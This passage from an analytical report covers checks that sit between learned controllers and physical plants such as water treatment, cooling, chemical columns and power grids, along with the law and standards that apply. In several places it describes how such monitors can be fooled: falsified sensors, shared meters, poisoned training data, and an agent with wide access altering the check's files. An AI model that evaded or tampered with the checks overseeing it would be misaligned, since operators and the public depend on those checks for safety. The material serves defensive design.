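The method still depends on the rules. "Never open both valves" refers only to the controller's outputs, but a rule about liquid in a compressor also requires a model of how the refrigerant behaves. An intruder who switches a valve to manual may also be using a function that the approved program already contains. At the food plant, a code verifier might have caught the erased configuration if the change had been uploaded through it, but it would not necessarily have stopped anyone from holding the valves open.

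### Water balance on the SWaT testbed

Much of the research on physical checks for process plants uses SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small six-stage treatment plant in Singapore. A common method looks for broken invariants, relations that always hold while the plant and its sensors work properly. Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026), in *BALLAST*, use one based on the conservation of water. For a tank that holds a volume $V$, with inflow $q_{\text{in}}$ and outflow $q_{\text{out}}$, they compute

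$$r=\left|\frac{dV}{dt}-q_{\text{in}}+q_{\text{out}}\right|.$$

The level sensor gives the change in volume, and the valve and pump commands give the expected flows. In the first tank, the open valve lets in 2.5 cubic metres an hour and the pump removes 1.8, so the tank should gain 0.7. If the sensor reports a constant level, the difference $r$ between the expected and reported change is 0.7, which exceeds the researchers' threshold of 0.35. The alarm alone cannot show whether the sensor is wrong or the equipment is not following its commands.

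A threshold on the rate also lets small errors accumulate. If the sensor reports a gain of 0.4 cubic metres an hour instead of 0.7, $r$ is 0.3 and no alarm sounds, but after ten hours the tank holds three cubic metres more than the sensor indicates. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues suggest comparing the measured level with one calculated by adding up the flows, another check with a memory. An intruder who falsified both the sensor readings and the record of commands could still make the two levels match.

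This invariant would not detect a harmful command that the equipment carried out, even if the sensor readings were accurate. If the inlet valve stays open until the tank overflows, the water balance still holds until the tank is full. Engineers can add invariants based on the plant's control logic, for example that the inlet valve is closed whenever the level is above a certain mark. The monitor then raises an alarm before the tank is full, but the water is already flowing, and someone has to act on the alarm.

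The same balance can prevent damage if a check uses it to predict the tank's level. Suppose the tank has room for another 0.7 cubic metres and, with the inlet valve open and the pump running, will be full in an hour. If someone asks to stop the pump, the check can calculate that the tank would then fill in about 17 minutes, and release the command only if the valve will close before that. Prevention uses the same physics as detection, which compares sensor readings with what should have happened, but it also needs a forecast, a limit and the ability to block the command.

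### BALLAST and automated defences

Defensive software can disturb a plant as well. Some defences keep changing the controllers' network addresses so that an intruder's map of the network soon goes out of date. If a change delays or drops a message just as a valve is due to move, the valve stays in the wrong position until the controller's next cycle, half a second later on SWaT. BALLAST also changes addresses, but only after each change passes a check against a model of the plant.

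A reinforcement-learning program proposes how often to change the addresses and by what pattern. A neural network trained on five days of normal SWaT records then takes the last 50 seconds of measurements and forecasts the next ten. The safe set consists of ranges for two tank levels and for the water's acidity. For the first tank the range is 500 to 800 mm, with two margins inside it:

| Part of the margin | Size |
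|---|---|
| Fixed guard band | 30 mm |
| Forecast error that the model exceeded only 1% of the time | about 11 mm |
| Levels that the check accepts | about 541 to 759 mm |

The check also refuses a change if the forecast is physically impossible, given how fast the tank can fill or drain, or if installing the new addresses would take more than 50 milliseconds. Refusing an address change does much less harm than refusing an operator's command, because the plant keeps running normally with its old addresses and loses only some protection against intruders.

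Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues ran 50 half-hour trials and counted a violation whenever a quantity stayed outside its range for two successive one-second readings. They compared BALLAST with running no defence and with two schemes that have no plant model. One of those changes addresses when traffic looks suspicious. The other, RL-MTD, is also a learned controller:

| Scheme | Violations in 50 trials | Error in holding the setpoint | Hostile probes that found a device |
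|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 0.042 | 99.5% |
| Change on suspicion | 1 | 0.120 | not given |
| RL-MTD | 5 | 0.920 | 12.4% |
| BALLAST without its check | 8 | 1.250 | not given |
| BALLAST | 0 | 0.048 | 14.8% |

The fourth row is the most informative because it isolates the effect of the check. The same learned controller caused eight violations without the check and none with it. With the check, intruders found devices only slightly more often than under RL-MTD. The researchers infer from the rewards during training that the check refused about a tenth of the proposed changes.

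Even with zero affected trials, the true rate could be as high as 5.8% of half-hour runs at 95% confidence, and the difference between zero and five affected trials narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p=0.056$). The plant was also a simulation, although the abstract describes results "on the SWaT testbed". The experiment has one advantage over Malik's and Rafy's main tests, in which the check and the simulated grid shared the same model. Here the check used a neural network trained on plant records, while separate physical equations simulated the plant, so the check's forecasts had some real error.

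The researchers then made that error worse by altering the check's assumptions about a pump and a valve while leaving the simulated plant unchanged:

| Error in the plant model | Violations in 50 trials | Hostile probes detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94.2% |
| Pump efficiency 5% lower | 0 | 91.8% |
| Pump efficiency 10% lower | 1 | 87.5% |
| Valve friction 15% higher | 3 | 82.1% |
| Combined wear | 5 | 78.3% |

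With the combined error, BALLAST caused as many violations as RL-MTD, which has no plant model. The falling detection rate is a sign of false blocks. As the model becomes less accurate, the check blocks more address changes, so the plant gradually loses protection without any visible fault. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues advise operators to treat a falling detection rate as a reason for maintenance, not as evidence that the network is quiet.

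The paper also tests what happens if an intruder corrupts a tenth of the records used to train the model. The corrupted model approved a harmful change in 78.5% of trials, and in 12.1% when the water-balance monitor checked it independently. The improvement is large, but the paper reports 100 trials, each of which either succeeds or fails, so the percentages should be whole numbers. The paper does not explain the decimals.

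A simpler check might work as well. An address change disturbs the network for tens of milliseconds, whereas a tank takes minutes to respond. A ten-second forecast may therefore add little to a rule such as "change addresses only when every reading is near the middle of its range". The researchers say they did not test such a rule. Until someone does, the results support having a physical check, but not this neural network specifically.

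On a workstation, going from decision to new addresses took 21.9 milliseconds on average, well within the 50-millisecond limit. Real network switches may be slower. In measurements the paper cites, some switches confirmed a new rule up to 400 milliseconds before applying it, and one occasionally took 22 seconds. With such a switch, BALLAST would rely on a change that had not happened yet, as a grid check does when a breaker sticks.

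BALLAST does not examine valve or pump commands, so an intruder who already knows a controller's real address can still operate the inlet valve. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues therefore want it to work alongside checks on the commands, which could use the same plant model. They are preparing tests with industrial controllers and switches and expect the first results in early 2027.

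## Learned controllers running in real facilities

Most of the learned controllers described so far have run only in simulation. A few have operated real equipment for months or years, in cooling plants and at one chemical works. Another ran in a Chinese grid control centre, where it calculated commands from live data but probably did not send them. Nearly all the published results come from the organisations that built or used these systems:

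| Facility | What the controller sets | Interval | Who can override it | Who reports the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres, 2018 | Cooling equipment | 5 minutes | Data-centre operators | Google and DeepMind |
| Two commercial cooling plants, 2022 paper | Temperatures, flows, number of machines running | 5 minutes | The building-system provider and the developers | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
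| Distillation column in Japan, since 2022 | Two valves | Not published | Plant operators | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa |
| Jiangsu control centre, from 2019 | Generator voltages | 5 minutes | Not published | The developers and the utility |

### Two sets of limits in Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google moved from using a learned system to advise cooling operators to letting one control the cooling directly. From 2016, the system recommended settings and operators entered them by hand. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that this saved around 40% of cooling energy. But the operators complained that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The later direct-control system ran every five minutes, and at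 that pace a person would have had to consider 288 recommendations a day.

The later system sends its own commands. Software in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how each possible action would affect temperature and energy use. The software discards low-confidence actions and those that break limits set by the operators. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a second set of limits before carrying it out.

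The cloud stage is a consequence check. The local stage may be closer to an interlock, because Gamble and Gao do not say that it predicts anything. It can still stop a command that a fault in the cloud software has corrupted, but if the operators left the same hazard out of both lists, it adds no protection against that hazard. Google has not published either list.

If the system violates a limit, it enters a neutral state. Operators can also switch from AI control to the site's ordinary rules at any time. The software makes this switch gradually to avoid disturbing the plant.

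Google restricted the software to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows, which Gamble and Gao acknowledge gave up some savings. They report the company's own figures, an improvement of 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, compared with performance before AI control. The article doesn't include how many commands the local system refused, so an outsider cannot tell whether the second stage ever stopped any.

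*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may be a form of predictive control, which chooses actions by forecasting their results. A later paper by DeepMind and Google staff calls its own method reinforcement learning and describes the data-centre algorithm as similar. The label makes little difference to the design of a check, because in either case a neural network trained on data picks the command, and its forecast may be wrong.

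### Two cooling plants in detail

That later paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), gives a much fuller account. It describes running a learned controller on the chillers (machines that cool water for air conditioning) of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Trane, which supplies building-management systems, took part in the work.

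The controller chose 12 settings at a time, under two kinds of limit. There were 59 limits on the settings themselves, which the software could enforce exactly. Another 24 applied to later measurements, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, and these required a prediction. Ten neural networks each made one, and the software kept an action $a$ in state $x$ only if

$$\mu(x,a)+\alpha\,\sigma(x,a)\le u ,$$

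where $\mu$ is the average of the predictions, $\sigma$ is their spread, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ was set to 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. With a spread of 0.3 the action passes, and with a spread of 0.6 it fails. The margin therefore widens where the networks disagree. It gives no protection when all ten are wrong in the same direction, and this can easily happen because they learned from the same data.

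The controller usually chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use among those that passed. In 5% of decisions, it tried a less certain but promising action to gather data, subject to the same limits. The building's management system then ran its safety checks and could change the command before passing it to the equipment.

The existing rule-based program remained in place as a fallback. An operator had to turn a switch before the plant would accept the learned controller's commands. Control returned to the rules automatically if the controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if no action passed the checks. Trane and the developers could each disconnect the controller too, and after that Trane had to turn the switch again by hand.

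Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and the rules ran on alternate days, and the researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. They measured energy savings of about 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so the baseline was demanding. This makes the figures more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, though every author worked for one of the companies involved. The learned controller and the rules both met the 24 measurement limits most of the time, at about the same rate.

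The paper doesn't report how many commands were altered or how often control returned to the rules. It also cannot show how much the checks contributed, because the trials were too short to run the controller both with and without them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Faults that the cooling trials exposed

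The paper's account of what went wrong is its most useful part for other designers. Early versions of the neural networks made predictions that did not depend on the commands. They were trained on records of the rule-based program, which nearly always chose the same settings, so they could predict well from weather and demand alone. A check built on such a model would give every command the same result. The usual accuracy score did not reveal the fault, because the predictions matched the old records.

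Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time, for example from two chillers to one, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. To correct it, they reduced the number of inputs and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from operation under the rules. A utility that trained a check on years of routine switching could have the same problem, and this test would be an easy way to detect it.

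False blocks were common enough to need regular attention. Facility managers had never had to write down every limit in mathematical form, and some of the limits they supplied conflicted, so no action passed. At other times the old rule-based controller took a sensible action that the limits barred the learned controller from taking. The engineers found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and then relaxed the limits. A grid operator could test a check in a similar way, by running last year's switching orders through it to see which ones it would have blocked.

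Sensor errors caused a subtler problem. One limit held the plant's supply water to 45°F. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor, so the learned controller set that chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F at the supply sensor. The researchers count this as a success, and it was one if the supply sensor was right. If that sensor had been reading 2°F low, the water would have been at 47°F and the check would still have passed the command. The controller and the check relied on the same measurement, as the synchroniser and its check relay did at BC Hydro.

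### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The longest-running example is at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. A distillation column there separates substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in it has to stay at a steady level while the plant uses as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or a change in air temperature upsets this balance. Ordinary automatic control had failed to maintain it, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

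Yokogawa (2022), a maker of industrial control systems, announced that a reinforcement-learning program had run the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The program set the valve openings itself, whereas the cooling plants had an ordinary controller between the learned one and the equipment.

According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the developers first trained the program on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The program then began moving the valves itself, within rule-based limits. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active throughout, and operators could stop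 the program and return to normal control.

The interlocks and emergency shutdown therefore worked as before, no matter who or what moved the valves. None of the published accounts describes a consequence check on individual valve movements. The developers made their predictions beforehand, in the simulator and during the review. This deployment is therefore evidence for careful testing, fixed limits and independent protection, but it provides little evidence about consequence checks.

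The companies report no manual takeover and no substandard product in the 840 hours. Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption of the program after nearly a year of testing and reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. The comparison covers only the steam formerly used to maintain the liquid level. In coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, Sakura said in 2026 that the program had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model. No outside body appears to have checked any of these figures.

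In Yokogawa's customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The staff also say that the program keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like it within 2%. The company's accounts of the model differ. The customer story says that a new version started in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown, while the 2023 announcement presents it as a strength that the same model could stay in use after such a shutdown. They may refer to different shutdowns, but a buyer who wants to know how well the model tolerates changes to a plant should ask Yokogawa.

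No account gives how many commands the limits blocked or whether any command triggered an interlock. Four years without a problem could mean that the program seldom issued dangerous commands, or that the limits blocked them. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to copy the design with looser limits.

The fallback may also become less reliable with time. Returning to normal control means operators adjust the two valves by hand again. Yokogawa lists relief from that work as a benefit and mentions the retirement of experienced staff as an industry problem. Operators who have rarely adjusted the valves by hand in four years may do it worse, and they would have to take over when conditions were already unusual.

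### Whether the Jiangsu controller acted

The best-known grid deployment is less clear. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, report that they installed a learned voltage controller in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company in November 2019. The controller belongs to a line of work called Grid Mind, which Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced on a simulated 14-bus grid in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Grid Mind is unrelated to Argonne's language-model agent GridMind.

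Every five minutes, the software took a snapshot of the grid around the city of Zhangjiagang and, in under 20 milliseconds, computed voltage setpoints for 12 generators in five power plants. The setpoints were meant to reduce the energy lost in the lines without breaking voltage or line limits.

The evidence suggests that the agent advised the operators or ran alongside them. The paper describes its results as numerical simulations on real snapshots and does not mention any setpoint reaching a generator. It also mentions a separate pilot, then under way, to apply learned voltage control "in a closed-loop form", which suggests that the first system did not already work that way. On *Grid Mind*, a developer's project page, Duan calls the agent closed-loop but also says that it supports grid operators. An abstract for a 2024 talk at MERL, a research laboratory, refers to real-world applications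 without giving details.

Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the researchers collected 7,249 snapshots. They report that the software gave valid setpoints for 99.41% of them and cut line losses by an average of 3.6%. Of 1,019 snapshots with a voltage outside its limits, it fully corrected 1,014. All these results come from power flow calculations, so the 3.6% reduction is predicted rather than measured.

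The remaining 0.59% is about 43 snapshots. At one every five minutes, 7,249 snapshots cover about 25 days, so the software would have produced between one and two invalid sets of setpoints a day. This is the closest figure to a count of refused commands from any of these deployments. But the paper doesn't define "valid" or describe a gate that would have stopped the invalid commands. The power flow it mentions for verifying the controls is used to calculate rewards during training.

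The separate test of the trained software is also weak. The researchers made extra copies of the snapshots and shuffled them before splitting them into training and test data, so most test cases probably also appeared in the training data.

Di Shi, one of the Jiangsu authors, later worked with engineers from the grid operator ISO New England. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote that practical use of such controllers on power grids "remains nascent". Their own tests were simulations. Because Shi had helped install the Jiangsu system, this assessment is a good reason not to treat that system as proof that learned controllers already run grids.

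### Tools that recommend switching

European grid operators have mostly treated learned controllers as a source of advice. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020), writing with the Dutch operator TenneT, described agents that suggest switching actions to control-room staff, and tested one only in simulation. Contributors from RTE, Britain's National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz drew on their own experience to supply working rules and safety limits for the benchmark *RL2Grid*. *RL2Grid* concludes that existing methods struggle with the physical limits and long planning horizons of real grids. Neither publication reports a tool in control-room use.

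In the United States, Argonne National Laboratory similarly presents GridMind, which uses language models, as software that makes recommendations and does not replace operators. The research supports a consortium on self-improving AI models within the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI to speed up research.

Keeping a person in charge of the command is sensible at this stage, but commands still need a check. Google's operators tired of vetting cooling settings, and a grid operator who receives a switching proposal can't work out the new flows in their head. The tool should show the operator the power flow that would result from each proposal, computed by software that the agent does not control.

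### Why setpoints reached operation first

Adjusting a cooling setpoint is a better first job for a learned controller than operating a breaker. A small change in the setpoint normally has a small effect, and the next command can reverse it five minutes later. The local controller and the old rules also remain in place. If the software makes a mistake, the building usually gets a little warm or uses more energy before anyone is in danger. Opening a breaker moves the line's whole flow at once, and may be impossible to reverse during a cool-down.

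Simple limits also work better on setpoints. For a setpoint $u_k$ sent at step $k$, a bound and a rate limit require

$$u_{\min}\le u_k\le u_{\max},\qquad |u_k-u_{k-1}|\le r .$$

These limits need no model of the plant and take almost no computing. At one of the cooling plants, the chiller temperature could range from 40°F to 52°F. If a rate limit allowed a change of 0.5°F every five minutes, a faulty controller would need 24 commands to go from one end of the range to the other, which would leave two hours for staff to notice or an alarm to go off.

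The protection this gives depends on how fast the plant responds. Suppose the water takes 20 minutes to respond fully to a new setpoint. The controller can send four commands before the first has had its full effect, so the water temperature may still change by up to 2°F after an alarm sounds. The alarm therefore has to be set at least 2°F inside the real limit, or the controller has to change the setpoint more slowly.

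A rate limit can restrict how often a breaker operates, but it cannot make the first opening smaller. A bound on breaker commands is a list of the breakers the controller may operate, but a breaker that is safe to open at night may be unsafe to open in the evening.

The cooling trials also support this distinction, because they included some switching. To prevent wear, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Before stopping one, the controller therefore had to check that the others could provide enough cooling for two hours, but its neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues used fixed rules for this decision instead of the learned model. They also left out the order in which chillers start and stop, since balancing the machines' running hours requires planning over weeks.

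A command's size and reversibility probably matter more than whether it is continuous. Diao and colleagues mentioned a planned closed-loop pilot that would switch capacitors and reactors, which raise or lower voltage, in one small zone. Each switching operation is discrete, but the device's size limits its effect. A controller may still switch too many devices. In simulations by Shi and colleagues, one agent adjusted about 16 voltage-regulating transformers per correction, and about 11 after the researchers rewarded it for leaving equipment alone. A firm cap on the number of adjustments would be more dependable than a reward.

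Bounds and rate limits apply to each command separately, so they miss harmful combinations. Suppose a tank's inlet and outlet valves may each be between 20% and 80% open, and every 10 percentage points of opening lets through 1 cubic metre an hour. With the inlet at 80% and the outlet at 20%, both settings are within bounds, but the tank gains 6 cubic metres an hour until it overflows. A controller could reach that state through small steps that the rate limits permit. Bounds alone would also have allowed violations on the Jiangsu grid, where voltages had to stay between 0.97 and 1.07 times normal but the researchers' example range for the setpoints was 0.9 to 1.1.

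A high-level switch that closes the inlet is enough for the tank. On the grid, the voltage at one substation depends on the settings of several power plants and on demand, and no local switch can correct it without affecting the others. Running a power flow on the complete set of proposed setpoints before sending any of them is therefore worth the extra computation, and it would easily finish in the five minutes between commands.

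## What official guidance and law require of AI in control systems

Governments have asked for human oversight, fallbacks and testing for AI in control systems, but none of the main laws and guidance documents requires anyone to predict the physical result of each command before sending it. Some existing rules are still relevant to such predictions. North American grid operators must regularly assess what the next failure would do, and functional-safety standards set an independence requirement that many of the published checks would not meet.

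### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The document is advice for owners of critical infrastructure and creates no legal duties.

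The agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because these models can produce plausible but false information. The agencies count equipment damage as a safety issue, so many breaker commands are safety decisions. A language model could therefore propose these commands but should not give final approval.

The advice is less clear about other kinds of AI. The same document lists small trained models that already run inside local controllers, including some that help keep equipment in a known safe state. The agencies do not say how they would treat a reinforcement-learning grid controller, which is neither a language model nor a small classifier.

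The guidance advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. It warns that when AI influences control directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If AI changes the control logic, the guidance recommends using safety thresholds or separate sensors to create points where a person can step in. It does not call for a person to approve every command.

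Owners should also be able to return any AI-enabled process to ordinary automation or manual control, and should decide beforehand how poor the AI's output must be before they switch. The cooling plants and the Yokkaichi column had such fallbacks. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to take over, so they need to practice manual control regularly.

The passages on operating limits and testing come closest to a check on a command's physical consequences. The agencies recommend safe operating bounds for devices, but mainly to detect that a model has drifted or that someone has interfered with it. They also suggest checking that an AI agent's outputs stay within expected bounds. An operator could do this with a fixed range, without predicting what a command would do.

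The guidance recommends testing the AI system first on separate test equipment, then in more realistic set-ups with real hardware, and only then in production. It also recommends continued validation in simulation. All of this tests the system before deployment, so a controller that passed every test could still send a harmful command later, in a state that nobody had simulated.

The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system without giving it a lasting route back in. This works when the AI only makes suggestions and a person enters them by hand. An AI agent that sends its own commands needs a route in, and that route is the natural place for a release gate to check them.

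### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. The list includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, design for human oversight, and show that their systems are accurate and robust. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

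The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Recital 55, part of the explanatory text that guides interpretation, narrows this for critical infrastructure to systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. It includes water-pressure monitors among its examples and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

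The definition gives odd results when applied to a learned controller that issues switching commands and a conventional program that vets them:

| Question | Learned controller | Conventional check |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, it learned its behaviour from data | Probably not, people wrote its equations and limits |
| Could its failure endanger people or property? | Yes | Yes, if it releases a harmful command |
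| Does it protect the grid or run it? | Mostly runs it | Protects it |
| Is it high-risk under Annex III? | Arguable | Probably not |

The controller fits the definition in the Act's main text, because a bad switching command can endanger people. But if the controller is meant to reduce losses or route power, its provider could use the recital to argue that it runs the grid rather than protects it. That argument would be weaker for a controller sold to relieve overloads. The provider's own description matters a great deal, because a system's treatment under the Act depends on its intended purpose.

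The check fits the recital's description of a safety component almost perfectly, since it exists to protect the grid and power would still flow without it. But the Act does not treat software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, and a check that calculates power flows and compares them with line ratings does only that. The Act could therefore cover neither the check, because it is not AI, nor the controller, because it is not a safety component.

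Replacing the calculation with a neural network, as the Florida researchers did, could bring the check within the Act. But this is uncertain because the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some learned models that only speed up an established physical simulation. A company might also present a check like the Illinois monitor as a cybersecurity product, since its designers had intruders in mind. The exclusion for cybersecurity products should not apply if the check also screens for operators' honest mistakes, because cybersecurity would then not be its only purpose.

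These readings of the text are not settled law. A utility that buys a learned controller would be prudent to treat it as high-risk, since the duties for high-risk systems are mostly what a careful operator would want anyway. None of them specifically requires predicting each command's physical effect. A provider might manage risk with a consequence check, but could also use fixed limits or a human supervisor.

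### Independence from the controller

Standards for software that guards dangerous equipment long predate these laws. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. The two standards require designers to consider whether a single fault could disable both the controller and the safety function that guards against its errors. If the safety system in a process plant shares a part with the ordinary controls, the designer must show that a failure of that part would not compromise protection.

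The reason is easy to see in numbers. Suppose a share $s$ of all harmful commands comes from a fault that also blinds the check, and that the check misses a fraction $m$ of the rest. The share of harmful commands it releases is then

$$s+(1-s)\,m .$$

If a check misses every harmful command caused by a fault it shares with the controller, and 1% of the rest, its performance depends heavily on how many faults they share. With no shared faults, it releases 1 in 100 harmful commands. If shared faults cause a fifth of the harmful commands, it releases about 21 in 100, and making it ten times better at catching the others only lowers that to about 20. Beyond a certain point, separating the check from the controller helps more than improving the check's calculation.

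The most likely weakness in a grid check is that it shares measurements with the controller. If a meter reports 60 MW on a line that carries 90, the controller may propose to put more power on that line, and the command will pass the check. BC Hydro's synchroniser and check relay failed together in this way. A check on the whole grid can't have its own meter on every line, but it can test whether the readings are consistent. Power flowing into a substation must equal power flowing out, apart from small losses, so one wrong meter often shows up as an imbalance. The owner can add separate meters where an error would do the most harm.

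**A shared network model** causes the same problem, but the error is harder to notice because a wrong line rating produces no imbalance. A second power-flow program from another supplier would not help if it read the same ratings, so someone has to compare the ratings with the equipment. With separate models, if the controller's model shows that a line has returned to service and the check's model does not, the check may refuse good commands until someone updates its model.

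A shared computer is the easiest problem to avoid. A crash, a full disk or an intruder can stop both programs at once, and an agent with wide access might change the check's files. A separate machine with separate passwords solves most of this, provided commands cannot reach the equipment while that machine is down. Mashima and colleagues recommended a separate server for a similar reason.

IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction an engineer may assume from protection inside the ordinary control system to a factor of ten, unless that system itself meets the standard. In effect, the engineer must assume that the protection fails at least once in ten demands, whatever the supplier's test results. The standard does not apply to a grid control centre, but the limit is a sensible starting point for a consequence check there. A hazard that needs a hundredfold reduction would also need another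 safeguard, such as a relay or an interlock.

The standards also advise caution about using AI inside the safety function. IEC 61508 recommends against AI-based fault correction at all but the lowest of its four safety integrity levels. Conventional software is easier to certify, which is another reason to build a check from equations and written limits where time allows.

### What grid operators must already assess

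NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in North America, and utilities can face penalties for breaking them. The transmission operations standards require operators to study the next day's expected conditions, including planned outages, and prepare for any limit that the grid might exceed. During the day, operators must ensure that someone assesses the grid at least once every 30 minutes. This assessment covers present conditions and what would follow the loss of an element, and takes account of line ratings, outages, the state of protection systems and known limits on phase angle.

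If an operator opens a line and the next assessment finds a problem, the operator must act on it. The most serious limits guard against cascading failures across a region. If the system exceeds one of them, the operator must bring it back within the limit by a set deadline, which varies by limit but can be no longer than 30 minutes.

These duties cover much of what a consequence check does for planned work. But the real-time assessment is required only at set intervals, so an unplanned command sent five minutes after one assessment may come 25 minutes before the next. In 2003, the two Swiss lines tripped only 24 minutes apart. Many control centres run the calculation far more often than the rule demands, and a careful operator studies a switching operation before doing it, but the standards do not require a separate prediction before each command is sent.

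Under another NERC standard, when an operator gives a spoken instruction to change the state of the grid, the recipient normally repeats the instruction and the operator confirms or corrects it. This catches a misheard breaker number but, like the schema check on an agent's tool call, cannot show how opening the correct breaker will affect the grid.

NERC's standards assign these tasks to certified human operators, and how they apply to a learned controller is unsettled. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) raises the question of whether a violation caused by an AI-driven decision would bring the same enforcement as one caused by a person. It adds that NERC's cybersecurity standards (CIP) require strict control of access and software changes. A company may find this hard to satisfy if its AI supplier updates the model often. A conventional check on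 the model's commands changes less often, but the model may change weekly, and each update makes past results from the two together somewhat less informative.

Tom Alrich, who has written about the CIP standards since 2013, argues in Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* that AI agents should never control systems that run the bulk grid. He writes that nobody can fully audit a language model or be confident that a repaired fault will not return in another form. He strongly opposes changing the access rules so that an agent could qualify much as a vetted employee does, which some people in the industry had discussed.

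His argument is good against trusting the agent alone. It is less convincing against an agent behind a release gate, which he does not discuss, because an auditor can examine the gate's equations and limits without understanding the language model. He also asks for complete certainty that an agent will never invent an emergency. No operator or relay offers that, and the N-1 rule exists because equipment fails. The harder problem, which appeared at the food plant, is that a gate protects only against the kinds of damage its author thought of.

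Alrich does not object to a language model that advises an authorised person. The CIP rules apply to systems that could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and he thinks a model that only advises could not. But an operator can follow a suggestion in seconds. The distinction between advice and control holds only if the operator really makes the decision, which is doubtful when someone approves suggestions all day.

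Grid institutions' publications on AI have so far been mostly educational. NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in 2024, but it is not a standard. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of recommendations that help operators decide faster. Texas RE (2026), which oversees compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, held a talk in March on examples of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce its risks.

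### State regulators begin to ask

In August 2026 Mondaq reported that no US state utility commission had issued guidance on operational AI, and that only Arizona had opened a formal examination. Arizona had asked electric, gas and water utilities about their use of AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

New York went further a few weeks later, on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered gas, water and electric utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. The first reports are due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service called the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure a new category of risk. The commission will use the utilities' answers to decide what rules it needs. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility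 AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, described the order as an audit, but it requires an inventory of AI use and does not test any system.

WXXI News lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses of AI. None involves sending commands to equipment, so the first reports may contain little about learned controllers.

In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked their state's regulator for a similar review. They cited statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools (Keller, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, 2026). In their petition, they requested details of each system, the level of human oversight and the rules for its use (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

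Regulators could ask whether the software can send a command itself, what checks the command before it reaches the equipment, and how often that check or a person has rejected one. The answers would tell them more than a statement such as "a human reviews the output." The companies that run learned controllers in cooling and chemical plants have not published rejection counts, but a regulator could require utilities to report them.

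### Should a person approve every command?

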